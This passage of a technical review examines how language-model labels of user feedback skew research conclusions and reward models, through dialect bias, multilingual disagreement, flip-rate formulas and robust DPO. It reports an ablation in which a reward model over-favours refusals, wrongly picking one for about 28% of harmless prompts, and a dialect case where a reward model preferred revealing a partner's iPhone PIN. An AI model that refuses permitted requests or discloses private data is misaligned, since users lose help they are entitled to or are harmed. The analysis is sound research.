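Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this on a much larger scale. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, including stance, politeness and hate speech, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

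They ran each test with human labels and again with each model's labels. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

Conclusions drawn from the models' labels were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models, tests found a difference in 26% of cases where none existed. Where there was a real difference, they missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. With labels from the weakest models, they reversed up to 16% of real differences.

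On one task, some of the models' labels had an F1 score of 93% but led to wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, the labels gave worse results than simulated labels with the same F1 score and purely random errors. This suggests the models' errors were related to the groups being compared.

Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Their statistical model explained only 15% of the variation. Of that explained part, 57% came from whether the test had found a significant difference, 21% from the task, 7.7% from the F1 score and about 0.1% from the type of prompt. The F1 score therefore accounted for just over 1% of all the variation.

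Prompts may matter more than this result suggests, because the analysis recorded only whether a prompt included worked examples and how detailed it was. If a better prompt raised the F1 score, the benefit would count under F1. The choice of model and wording together mattered a great deal. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one tested combination produced a statistically significant one.

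The 31% figure includes many cases where the p-value was close to the significance threshold. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are almost the same evidence, but they count as opposite conclusions because the threshold is 0.05. When the human labels gave a p-value just above the threshold, the models' labels produced a false positive almost 70% of the time. A second set of human labels would probably have changed some of these conclusions too.

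However, error rates remained substantial far from the threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 40% on average. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models generally did better, so the best current models may have lower error rates.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two converters with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different messages, so replacing one with the other can change the result. Yang and Wang compared models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Pairs of models that each got more than 60% right gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions.

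Two models that are each right on 95% of such questions can disagree on at most 10% of them, so stronger models must disagree less. This is less reassuring for feedback, because the models that turn it into labels are often much less accurate.

Yang and Wang's reanalyses of two published studies provide better evidence of systematic differences than the disagreement does. Yang and Wang treat the disagreement as evidence because the models ran with settings that remove chance variation, but a model can make the same mistake every time without the mistake being related to anything that matters.

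The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. Based on trained raters' scores of the pupils' essays on social studies, the programme had an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight language models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. Scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated best with the human scores (0.73) but gave a fairly low estimate of the effect. The estimate closest to the human one came from Gemma-3-27B, whose scores had a correlation of 0.65.

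The second study tested whether Russian state television linked Russian officials to good economic news more than to bad. Labels from crowd workers showed that it did, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from gpt-oss-120b also showed this, but those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B showed the opposite. Gemma and gpt-oss-120b gave different labels to about half of the news items. The crowd workers may have made mistakes too, so the reversal doesn't prove that Gemma was wrong, but it shows that a model can be the best choice for one text-labelling task and a poor or at least doubtful choice for another.

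### Dialect and topic

Some of the clearest evidence that errors depend on the speaker concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion labels on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect. The correct labels for that half came only from African American annotators who spoke the dialect.

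GPT-4o-mini wrongly labeled the dialect tweets as angry 2.8 times as often as the other tweets, and it missed joy in them four times as often. SpanEmo, a smaller model that researchers often use to label emotions, wrongly labeled 60% of the dialect tweets as angry, compared with 25% of the others.

The problem didn't show up in scores averaged across all emotions. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 57% and a recall of 69% on the dialect tweets, compared with 55% and 70% on the full set. Comparing a model's labels with those of ordinary annotators could also miss the problem, because on anger, joy and disgust the models agreed more with annotators who didn't speak the dialect than with those who did.

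The study's weaknesses are that its tweets are from 2010 to 2014, only three annotators spoke the dialect, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets had just one annotator. Tweets also differ from feedback on an assistant. But even a small false-alarm rate matters in chat logs, because most messages are neutral. Suppose two groups each send 170 complaints and 820 neutral messages. A converter finds every complaint, but also mistakes 2% of one group's neutral messages for complaints and 5.6% of the other's, the same ratio of 2.8. It will record about 186 complaints from the first group and 216 from the second.

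Toxicity classifiers show a similar gap. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that toxic-bert, a small model, gave an average toxicity score of 0.28 to texts in African American English and 0.15 to texts in standard American English. The scores came from separate collections of texts, so differences in topic may explain some of the gap.

Accuracy can also vary widely with the topic. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy at detecting toxic text ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the social group the text was about. It was 20% higher on text written by GPT-3 than on text written by people, so a converter that does well on synthetic comments may do worse on real ones.

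Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used matched texts to separate the effect of dialect from that of content. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, still did worse on reasoning problems in African American English than on the same problems in standard English. In nine smaller open models, the dialect version lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while adding typos or translating the problems lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Solving problems is a different task from reading feedback, but the result is a reason not to assume that the gap has disappeared in newer models.

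### Other kinds of English and other languages

There is less evidence about people who write English as a second language. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes a benchmark, BESSTIE, that tested whether models trained on "inner-circle" English, such as British or Australian English, could handle "outer-circle" varieties, such as Indian English. The models did worse on the outer-circle varieties, especially with sarcasm. This is only a rough guide to how a converter would treat people who are still learning English, because many speakers of Indian English are fluent.

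Most of the evidence on languages other than English comes from models that judge responses, not models that read users' comments. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had models judge the same material in different languages. On one task, the verdicts in Spanish and German agreed with the English ones with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.61. On a maths task, Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English ones no better than chance (kappa 0.002). According to the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the study's average kappa across languages was about 0.3.

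The same review describes a study in which a model agreed moderately with humans when it compared two responses (kappa 0.49) and less when it scored them one at a time (0.31). Agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that a model's labels differed from human ones by more than 5% in six of ten languages. The most disagreements concerned privacy in English and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) in the other languages. An accuracy figure for each language, averaged over topics, would not show this difference in topics.

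Users may also express dissatisfaction differently in different languages. Saito and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers may be less open about it, and that Polish users' messages may be harder to process because they often leave out accents. Both explanations are tentative because they are based on a few dozen conversations.

### Dialect in reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 finished reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. When a rule-based program translated the prompts and responses into African American English, the models chose the better response 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was significant for 12 of the 17. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly preferred a refusal, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it preferred a response that gave the PIN.

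All 17 models also gave higher scores to the original responses than to the translated ones. But on pairs of human-written texts, only six scored the mainstream version higher. The translations may have scored lower partly because they sounded unnatural, which could also explain some of the drop in accuracy.

Yang found no consistent preference either. Ten reward models scored the same answers to problems worded in standard English and in African American English. On average, scores were slightly higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning problems. A test on a single topic could therefore have suggested a bias in either direction.

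Neither study traced these effects to a converter. The reward models learned from preference data of many kinds, and their underlying language models could have had the same biases before that training.

### What carries over to reward learning

Ashwin, Baumann, Yang, Wang and their colleagues used the labels in regressions, not to train reward models. A reward model doesn't apply a significance test, so it can't make the near-threshold errors that Baumann and colleagues counted. A difference that is barely detectable in a large dataset is usually small, so getting it wrong would usually change the reward only slightly. The 31% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a reward model would learn the wrong preference.

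The condition on average errors still applies, but the variables in the comparison are now properties of the responses. A model fitted to numerical scores learns roughly the average label for each kind of response. If the average error differs between responses, the error can change their order, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

Errors that depend only on the speaker can also change the order when groups of users want different things. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and see the same mix of terse and detailed replies. As before, the converter recognises 90% of A's complaints and 60% of B's.

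| | Terse replies | Detailed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Group A complains about | 20% | 10% |
| Group B complains about | 10% | 22% |
| True average | 15% | 16% |
| Average the converter records | 12% | 11.1% |

Terse replies draw slightly fewer complaints, but the labels score detailed ones higher. The converter ranks the replies correctly within each group, so a reward model that could tell the groups apart from their prompts might learn what each one prefers. If it couldn't, it would learn group A's preference and apply it to everyone.

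## How wrong labels change a learned reward

In the last example, detailed replies drew slightly more complaints than terse ones, but they ranked higher under the converter's labels. Wrong labels can reverse a ranking or only make it less distinct, depending on how the errors are distributed. Two formulas show the difference, one for pairs of responses with a recorded preference and one for single responses labelled good or bad.

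### Flips at a constant rate

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a converter flips each preference with probability e, whatever the two responses are. The record favours A if people preferred A and the converter got it right, or if they preferred B and the converter got it wrong:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

At e = 0.2, a true preference of 95% becomes 77%, and one of 60% becomes 56%. As long as e is below 0.5, every preference moves towards 50% without crossing it, so the preferred response stays the same.

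Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that an ordinary reward model fits such data best when it matches the observed preference, not the true one. At e = 0.2, a true reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57, and a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22. Large gaps shrink more because the observed preference can't exceed 80%, which caps the learned gap at 1.39.

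This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A beats C by a true gap of 3, B beats D by 1.4, and D beats C by 1.4. B is then 2.8 above C, so A is better than B. With 20% of the labels flipped, A's gap over C shrinks to 1.22. B's two smaller gaps shrink to 0.76 each and add up to 1.52, so the reward model ranks B above A. More overlapping comparisons would make such a reversal less likely, but the guarantee covers only pairs that people compared.

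Constant flips also make data less valuable. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived an error bound for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The bound is proportional to

1 / (1 − 2e) × √(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Keeping the bound the same therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

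The amount of data also affects how close e can safely get to one half. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed a simplified case in which prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred answers. If the clusters are well separated, the error on new prompts stays near zero until e comes within a certain margin of one half. For n training pairs, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), which is 0.21 when n is 100 and 0.03 when n is 10,000.

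With real data, randomly flipping many labels can seriously damage a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used them to choose the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 then compared each choice with the starting model's default response. With a reward model based on Qwen-3-1.7B, the chosen response won 63.4% of the time with the original labels, 55.5% when 20% of the labels were randomly flipped, and 43.9% when 40% were. With the larger Llama-3.2-3B, the win rate fell only from 80.0% to 69.7%.

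The original labels contain errors before any are added. If 20% of them were wrong, randomly flipping 40% of all the labels would leave 44% wrong. Preference rates would then be only 12% as far from 50% as they would be with correct labels, which may be too weak a signal for a small model to learn from.

### Error rates that differ between responses

The second formula is for labels of good or bad. Let q be the share of users who approve of a response, a the converter's false-positive rate (how often it labels disapproval as approval) and b its false-negative rate (how often it misses approval). Then

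observed approval = (1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q.

If a and b are each constant across responses, the ranking stays the same as long as they add up to less than 1, even if they differ from each other. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, tested their noise-resistant reward model with error rates of 10% in one direction and 20% in the other. On all three datasets, it fitted the clean test labels about as well as it did with equal rates of 10% or 20%.

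The ranking can reverse when a or b differs between responses. Suppose users approve of 70% of an assistant's code fixes and 50% of its explanations. The converter never mistakes disapproval for approval, so a = 0. But it misses 40% of the approval for code fixes and only 10% of the approval for explanations, perhaps because satisfied programmers paste logs that look like complaints. The labels then show 42% approval for code fixes and 45% for explanations.

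| | Code fixes | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Approval missed (b) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Observed approval | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 |

A reward model trained on these labels would score explanations above code fixes, even though 83.5% of the labels would be correct if the assistant gave equal numbers of both. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all approval, the observed approval rates would be 0.51 for code fixes and 0.36 for explanations, which is the right order.

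When approval is rare, as it is in chat logs, false positives are more dangerous than missed approval. Suppose users praise 2% of one kind of response and 1% of another. The converter would have to miss more than half of the praise for the first kind to reverse the order. But false-positive rates of 0.5% for the first kind and 2% for the second would also reverse the order, because the observed rates would be 2.5% and 3.0%.

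Similar reversals can happen with pairs. A reward model learns across pairs which properties tend to go with being preferred, and errors can change that relationship while most labels are still right. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. If the converter flips 20% of all pairs at random, the longer response still wins 56% of the time. If all of those flips fall on pairs in which the longer response won, it wins only 40% of the time. The labels then favour shorter responses, although 80% of them are correct. Such concentration of errors also explains how the 572 wrong labels about refusals could do so much harm.

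### Random and length-dependent flips

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested both kinds of flip. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from 2023, with DPO on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the pairs. They picked the pairs at random in one condition, and in the other they picked them by response length to create a false preference for shorter responses. They presumably did this by swapping pairs in which the longer response had won.

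Cho and colleagues also tested two methods designed to resist bad labels, Dr. DPO from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) and their own GAPO. The table shows reward accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher implicit reward. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
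| DPO | Random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO | By length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

With ordinary DPO, randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 1 point, while flipping 10% based on length lowered it by 11.6 points, almost to chance. Length-dependent flips did more damage than random flips with every method and at every rate.

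The exact size of the difference is less certain. For random flips, all five Dr. DPO figures and two of the DPO figures match those in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* to one decimal place. Cho and colleagues may have reused these results, in which case some of the difference could come from comparing separate sets of runs. GAPO gives the cleanest comparison because it is Cho and colleagues' own method. It lost 1.2 points with 10% random flips and 3.5 points with 10% length-dependent flips. At 20%, the losses were 1.9 and 8.5 points.

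With length-dependent flips, DPO's accuracy drops to 51.7% at a flip rate of 10%, rises to 54.3% at 20% and 30%, and falls again to 52.0% at 40%. Cho and colleagues don't explain this pattern in their discussion of these results, but there are two plausible reasons for it.

One possible explanation for the 2.6-point rise in accuracy from 10% to 30% length-dependent flips is that the model had already learned the false preference at 10%. Once a model ranks responses mainly by length, more flips of the same kind teach it little. Its accuracy then depends on how often the preferred response in a test pair is the shorter one, which doesn't change with the flip rate. The rise could also be due to variation between runs. For random flips at 20% and 40%, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports DPO accuracies 1.6 and 1.8 points lower than Cho and colleagues do, with the same model and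 dataset, and the 2.6-point rise is not much larger than those differences. The results therefore don't show that 30% length-dependent flips are less harmful than 10%.

Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, and the way it weights pairs suggests why. For each pair, it computes h, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. The pair's weight is

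exp(h / β′) / (average of exp(h / β′) over all pairs),

where β′ controls how strongly the method favours pairs that the model already agrees with. For two pairs with h of −0.1 and −1.0, the default β′ of 1 gives weights of 1.42 and 0.58. A β′ of 0.1 gives almost all the weight to the first pair.

This helps with random errors because the model learns the general pattern from the correct majority, so the flipped pairs look improbable and lose weight. But once a model has learned that shorter is better, the flipped pairs look probable and many correct ones look improbable, so the method discounts correct labels. That could explain why Dr. DPO reached 44.9%, which is worse than guessing.

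GAPO instead briefly nudges the model in the direction that most weakens its preferences across a batch of pairs, then gives less weight to pairs whose preferences weaken a lot. This is only a rough way to find errors. In a test with 20% random flips, flipped pairs made up 30% of the lowest-weighted fifth and 17% of the highest-weighted fifth.

### Labels that are off by one step

Not every wrong label changes which response wins. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compared two responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their reward model learns a set of thresholds along with the rewards. The probability that a label is at or below a given level is

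σ(threshold for that level − reward gap),

so a larger gap makes stronger preferences more likely.

The researchers corrupted some of the labels and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. One kind of corruption moved a label one level up or down, with equal probability. The other replaced it with a random level. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

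| Labels corrupted | One level up or down | Random level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm. A one-level change can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference. Replacing a label with a random level often can. A label of +1 has a three-in-seven chance of becoming negative, so replacing half of all labels reverses about 21% of the preferences.

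The one-level changes went up and down equally often, so they mostly cancelled out. Afsharrad and colleagues call these changes "systematic" and credit the learned thresholds with absorbing them. A converter that always leaned towards the first response in a pair would be a different test. That lean would cancel out if the order within pairs were random, but not if, for example, the newer model's response always came first. The thresholds couldn't absorb the lean either, because the version tested forces them to be symmetric around zero.

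### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can build it into the loss. The simplest approach, conservative DPO, mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite preference:

(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) + e × L(rejected, chosen),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. This stops the model from becoming too sure of any label, but it biases the fit towards uncertainty. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the second term instead and rescales the result:

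robust loss = [(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e).

To see why this works, write L for the loss with the correct label and L′ for the loss with the flipped one. The label is correct with probability 1 − e and flipped with probability e. On average, the L′ terms cancel, which leaves

[(1 − e)² − e²] × L / (1 − 2e) = L.

So the average loss is the same as it would be with perfect labels.

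Robust DPO works well when the labels are flipped at random. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5 picked the trained model's responses over the starting model's 84.4% of the time with robust DPO and 69.8% with ordinary DPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports a smaller gain for Pythia-2.8B at the same flip rate, with a reward accuracy of 57.1% for robust DPO and 55.2% for ordinary DPO.

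The correction fails when the flip rate varies between kinds of pairs. If a developer assumes a rate of e, but the true rate for some kind of pair is e_k, the robust loss behaves like the ordinary loss on labels with a flip rate of

(e_k − e) / (1 − 2e).

Suppose a converter flips 60% of the preferences on one topic, which makes up a sixth of the data, and none on the other topics. The average flip rate is 10%, so the developer sets e to 0.1. For the badly labelled topic, the effective flip rate rises from 60% to 62.5%, and the model learns the wrong preferences even more firmly. For the other topics, the effective rate falls from 0% to −12.5%, which exaggerates preferences that were already correct, so that a true preference of 90% counts as 100%.

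A better estimate of the average flip rate wouldn't help either. For any assumed rate below 50%, the correction lowers flip rates that are below 50% and raises those above it, so it can strengthen a preference that errors have weakened but can't restore one they have reversed.

In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose e by cross-validation: they try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. If the same converter labelled the held-out data, this test won't reveal the converter's bias, because a model that has learned the bias will score well.

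Wang and colleagues propose a loss that tolerates some variation in the flip rate:

loss = −log[(exp(Δ) + c) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], with c = e / (1 − e),

where Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The ordinary loss keeps growing as the model disagrees more strongly with a label. This one levels off, so labels that conflict sharply with everything else the model has learned stop influencing it. The developer doesn't need to know the exact flip rate, only a value at least as high as the rate for any pair.

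However, the proof requires every pair's flip rate to be below one half, so it doesn't cover the topic with a 60% flip rate. It also assumes that one response in each pair is certainly better, so that any disagreement is an error. Wang and colleagues' experiments added only random flips, so they don't show how well the loss would work with a strongly biased converter.

### Small classifiers trained on a model's labels

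The experiments described so far added artificial errors to existing labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) studied errors that language models made themselves. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters labelled up to 5,000 texts for each of four tasks, after seeing three examples. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on those labels and compared it with a version trained on the datasets' original ("gold") labels.

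Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then macro-F1, averaged over five training runs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Task | Gold labels | 3B model's labels | 7B model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
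| Political stance in manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

The source of the labels hardly mattered for film reviews, a balanced and easy task. For tweets, a very unbalanced task, the 7B model's labels lowered accuracy by 7 points and macro-F1 by 19. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the language model and the classifier trained on its labels consistently did worse on the rarer categories. A larger labeller didn't always help, since the 3B model's labels produced a better tweet classifier than the 7B model's.

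Performance also levelled off early as the researchers added training data. They explain this by splitting the classifier's error into two parts:

total error ≈ (difference between the true labels and the language model's) + (error from having limited data).

More texts reduce only the second part.

The classifiers were also less consistent. With gold labels, 82% of the predictions about manifestos were the same in all five runs. This fell to 50% with the 3B model's labels and 30% with the 7B model's. A single training run could therefore give a misleading idea of how good a set of labels is.

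Lu and Smith came close to matching the gold labels by prompting the 7B model several times with different examples and using human labels wherever its answer changed. This raised macro-F1 from 60.6 to 78.0 for manifestos and from 56.5 to 74.1 for tweets. The method can't catch errors that the model makes every time.

The two Qwen models are from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer errors. But a reward model trained on chat feedback has to learn from categories that can be very rare, such as explicit praise.

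### Are 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF wrong?

Real preference data contain labeling errors, but the estimated share varies widely between datasets. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, which looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600 items) and 48% of SHP, which is based on Reddit votes, but only 6% of UltraFeedback, 4% of HelpSteer and 1% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

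The 39% is the share of labels flagged as suspicious, not confirmed as wrong, and it probably overstates the error rate. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model would agree with only 61% of them, but Cho and colleagues' models agreed with up to 66.8% of the test labels. If the test labels are as noisy as the rest, at most about a third of the labels can be wrong at random. The true share could be far lower, because a small model also makes many mistakes. The ordinary DPO model disagreed with 37% of the test labels, so a tool that relied on a similar model would flag about that share, whether the model or the label was right.

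The format of the data may also have inflated the figure. HH-RLHF contains roughly 170,000 pairs, so Pan and colleagues' 321,600 items are probably single responses, each labelled as chosen or rejected. A mediocre response would then be labelled chosen if it was paired with a terrible one, but rejected if it was paired with an excellent one. A classifier that sees only one response at a time can't predict such labels reliably, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

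Other estimates are lower. Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* notes that robust DPO did better on this dataset with an assumed flip rate of 10%. None of these figures comes from careful annotators rechecking the labels.

A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are good either. GPT-4 produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, and if it made the same mistake consistently, a classifier could learn to predict the mistake, and the tool would detect no conflict. In a dataset like Cho and colleagues', with enough length-dependent flips, the tool might even flag the correct labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, which assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones. Such tools are therefore best at finding scattered errors, which are usually less harmful than consistent ones.

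### Whether disagreement counts as noise

Some of what these estimates call noise may be real disagreement. Im and Li separate the two. In mislabelled data, each pair has a correct label, which annotators flip with probability e. In uncertain data, annotators choose the better response with probability

σ(true reward gap / ω),

where a larger ω means that their choices are closer to coin tosses. With ω = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, which expects people to disagree when two responses are about equally good.

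Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A to B. If all 100 judged carefully, none of the labels is wrong, and the correct reward gap is small, about 0.4. If a developer removes the 40 minority labels as errors, the remaining labels are unanimous, and the fitted gap becomes as large as training allows. The reward model then scores A far above B, even though people were divided. If the 40 people belong to a group with different needs, removing their labels also removes the evidence of what they want.

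The same 60–40 split could also come from 100 people who would all prefer A if they read carefully, 40 of whom clicked the wrong button. In that case the correct gap is large and the minority labels are errors. We can't tell these situations apart from the counts, but we could by asking the same people again, because careless mistakes would mostly disappear and settled differences of opinion would remain.

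Averaging over many annotators removes errors only if the errors don't lean in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Averaging wouldn't remove such a shift, even if each person worked independently. They propose ways to test this but haven't yet measured it.

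Using one language model to convert everyone's comments into labels makes shared errors more likely. If the model tends to misclassify terse comments as angry, for example, that error affects the whole dataset.

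## Refusals, praise for jailbreaks and personal requests

A converter that read every comment perfectly would still produce target errors. Suppose a user asks for help with credit card fraud, gets a refusal and replies, "useless, just answer the question". The label "negative" correctly describes the user's attitude, but a reward model trained on it will score the refusal too low.

### Correcting complaints about refusals

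Peng and colleagues found such complaints when they inspected a sample of labels for *WildReward* by hand. They then had gpt-oss-120b, the model that had produced the labels, recheck responses that users had apparently rejected or corrected. If the model judged that a response was a refusal and that the request was harmful or sensitive, they treated the complaint as unjustified. This step corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000.

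The prompt for this step contained the request and the response but not the complaint, so gpt-oss-120b couldn't separate users who wanted a harmful answer from users who accepted the refusal but objected to the lecture that came with it. The prompt lists violence, self-harm and sexual content as examples of harmful or sensitive content. Taken literally, that would justify refusing someone who asks how to support a friend who self-harms. But the prompt also lists "incorrectly flagged topics" as safe, so the model had some room for judgement.

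Peng and colleagues found that the step worked well but gave no accuracy figure. About 131,000 of the labels were negative, so wrongly accepting one in 230 as complaints about justified refusals would produce 572 mistakes. The real error rate is probably lower, since most responses obviously aren't refusals. But refusals aren't always easy to recognise. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used two models to label whether the first response in a conversation was a refusal, and their labels matched 89% of the time.

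Many of the 572 requests may also have been borderline. According to Kireyev, the public release of WildChat, which Peng and colleagues used, leaves out content that moderation tools flagged. The corrections therefore mostly concern requests that those tools did not flag but gpt-oss-120b labeled harmful or sensitive. Moderation tools miss a lot, so some of the requests were probably dangerous, but nobody has published a human check of them.

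### What the correction changed

Peng and colleagues tested the step by retraining their 4-billion-parameter reward model without it. They also tried leaving out the mined praise, meaning the positive labels they had given to neutral messages close to praise on a similar topic. The table shows percentage accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The better response is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless ones.

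| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| No mined praise | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| No refusal correction | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Neither | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Without the refusal correction, accuracy on harmful prompts fell by 62 points, while accuracy on harmless prompts rose by 25. Peng and colleagues emphasise the fall but don't discuss the rise, even though it means that the correction made the model less accurate on harmless prompts. The model trained on the full dataset chose the wrong response for 28% of harmless prompts, presumably by preferring a refusal.

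A reward model could produce this pattern by scoring every refusal higher, without getting any better at recognising harmful requests. A rough calculation can test this, assuming that the score gaps for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. A uniform increase large enough to raise accuracy on harmful prompts from 28.5% to 90.4% would lower accuracy on harmless prompts from 97.0% to about 50%. The actual figure was 72.0%, which suggests that the model also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But for the two models trained without mined praise, the same calculation predicts 83% on harmless prompts, and the actual figure was only 77.5%. The correction clearly made the reward model favour refusals, but it's uncertain whether it also made the model better at recognising when a refusal is appropriate.

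This is a single ablation on one benchmark, with one model size and apparently one training run per row. A 62-point change is too large to be random variation between training runs, but differences of a few points could be. Other benchmarks might also use a different boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Why so few labels mattered

The 572 labels were a tiny share of the dataset but a large share of its refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up fewer than 1% of responses in WildChat. If the same was true of the 186,000 training examples, fewer than 1,860 of them were refusals, and the 572 were at least 31% of those. Raising 572 scores from 1 to 4 would change the dataset's average score by less than 0.01, but it would raise the average score of 1,860 refusals by 0.92. The larger shift matters because a reward model learns to score refusals mainly from the refusals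 in its training data.

This explanation depends on what happened to the 572 labels, which Peng and colleagues don't make fully clear. They write that the step "fixes" the errors, which could mean that it made the labels positive or removed the examples. Their account of the retraining is also ambiguous. They write that they excluded the "corresponding data", but also that valid refusals get negative labels without the correction, which means those refusals stayed in the dataset.

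The results are more consistent with the step giving the 572 examples positive labels than with it only removing them. If it had only removed them, many of the remaining refusals would have been unjustified ones that had drawn complaints. Training on those would be unlikely to teach a reward model to favour refusals, yet this one favoured them for 90% of harmful prompts and probably for many harmless ones. This isn't conclusive, because Qwen3, the language model it was built from, may already have favoured refusals.

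If the labels did become positive, they probably made up most of the positive labels on refusals, since users rarely thank a model for refusing. In one group of WildChat conversations that Kireyev studied, 78% of non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The users in that group were unusually persistent, so the typical figure is probably lower.

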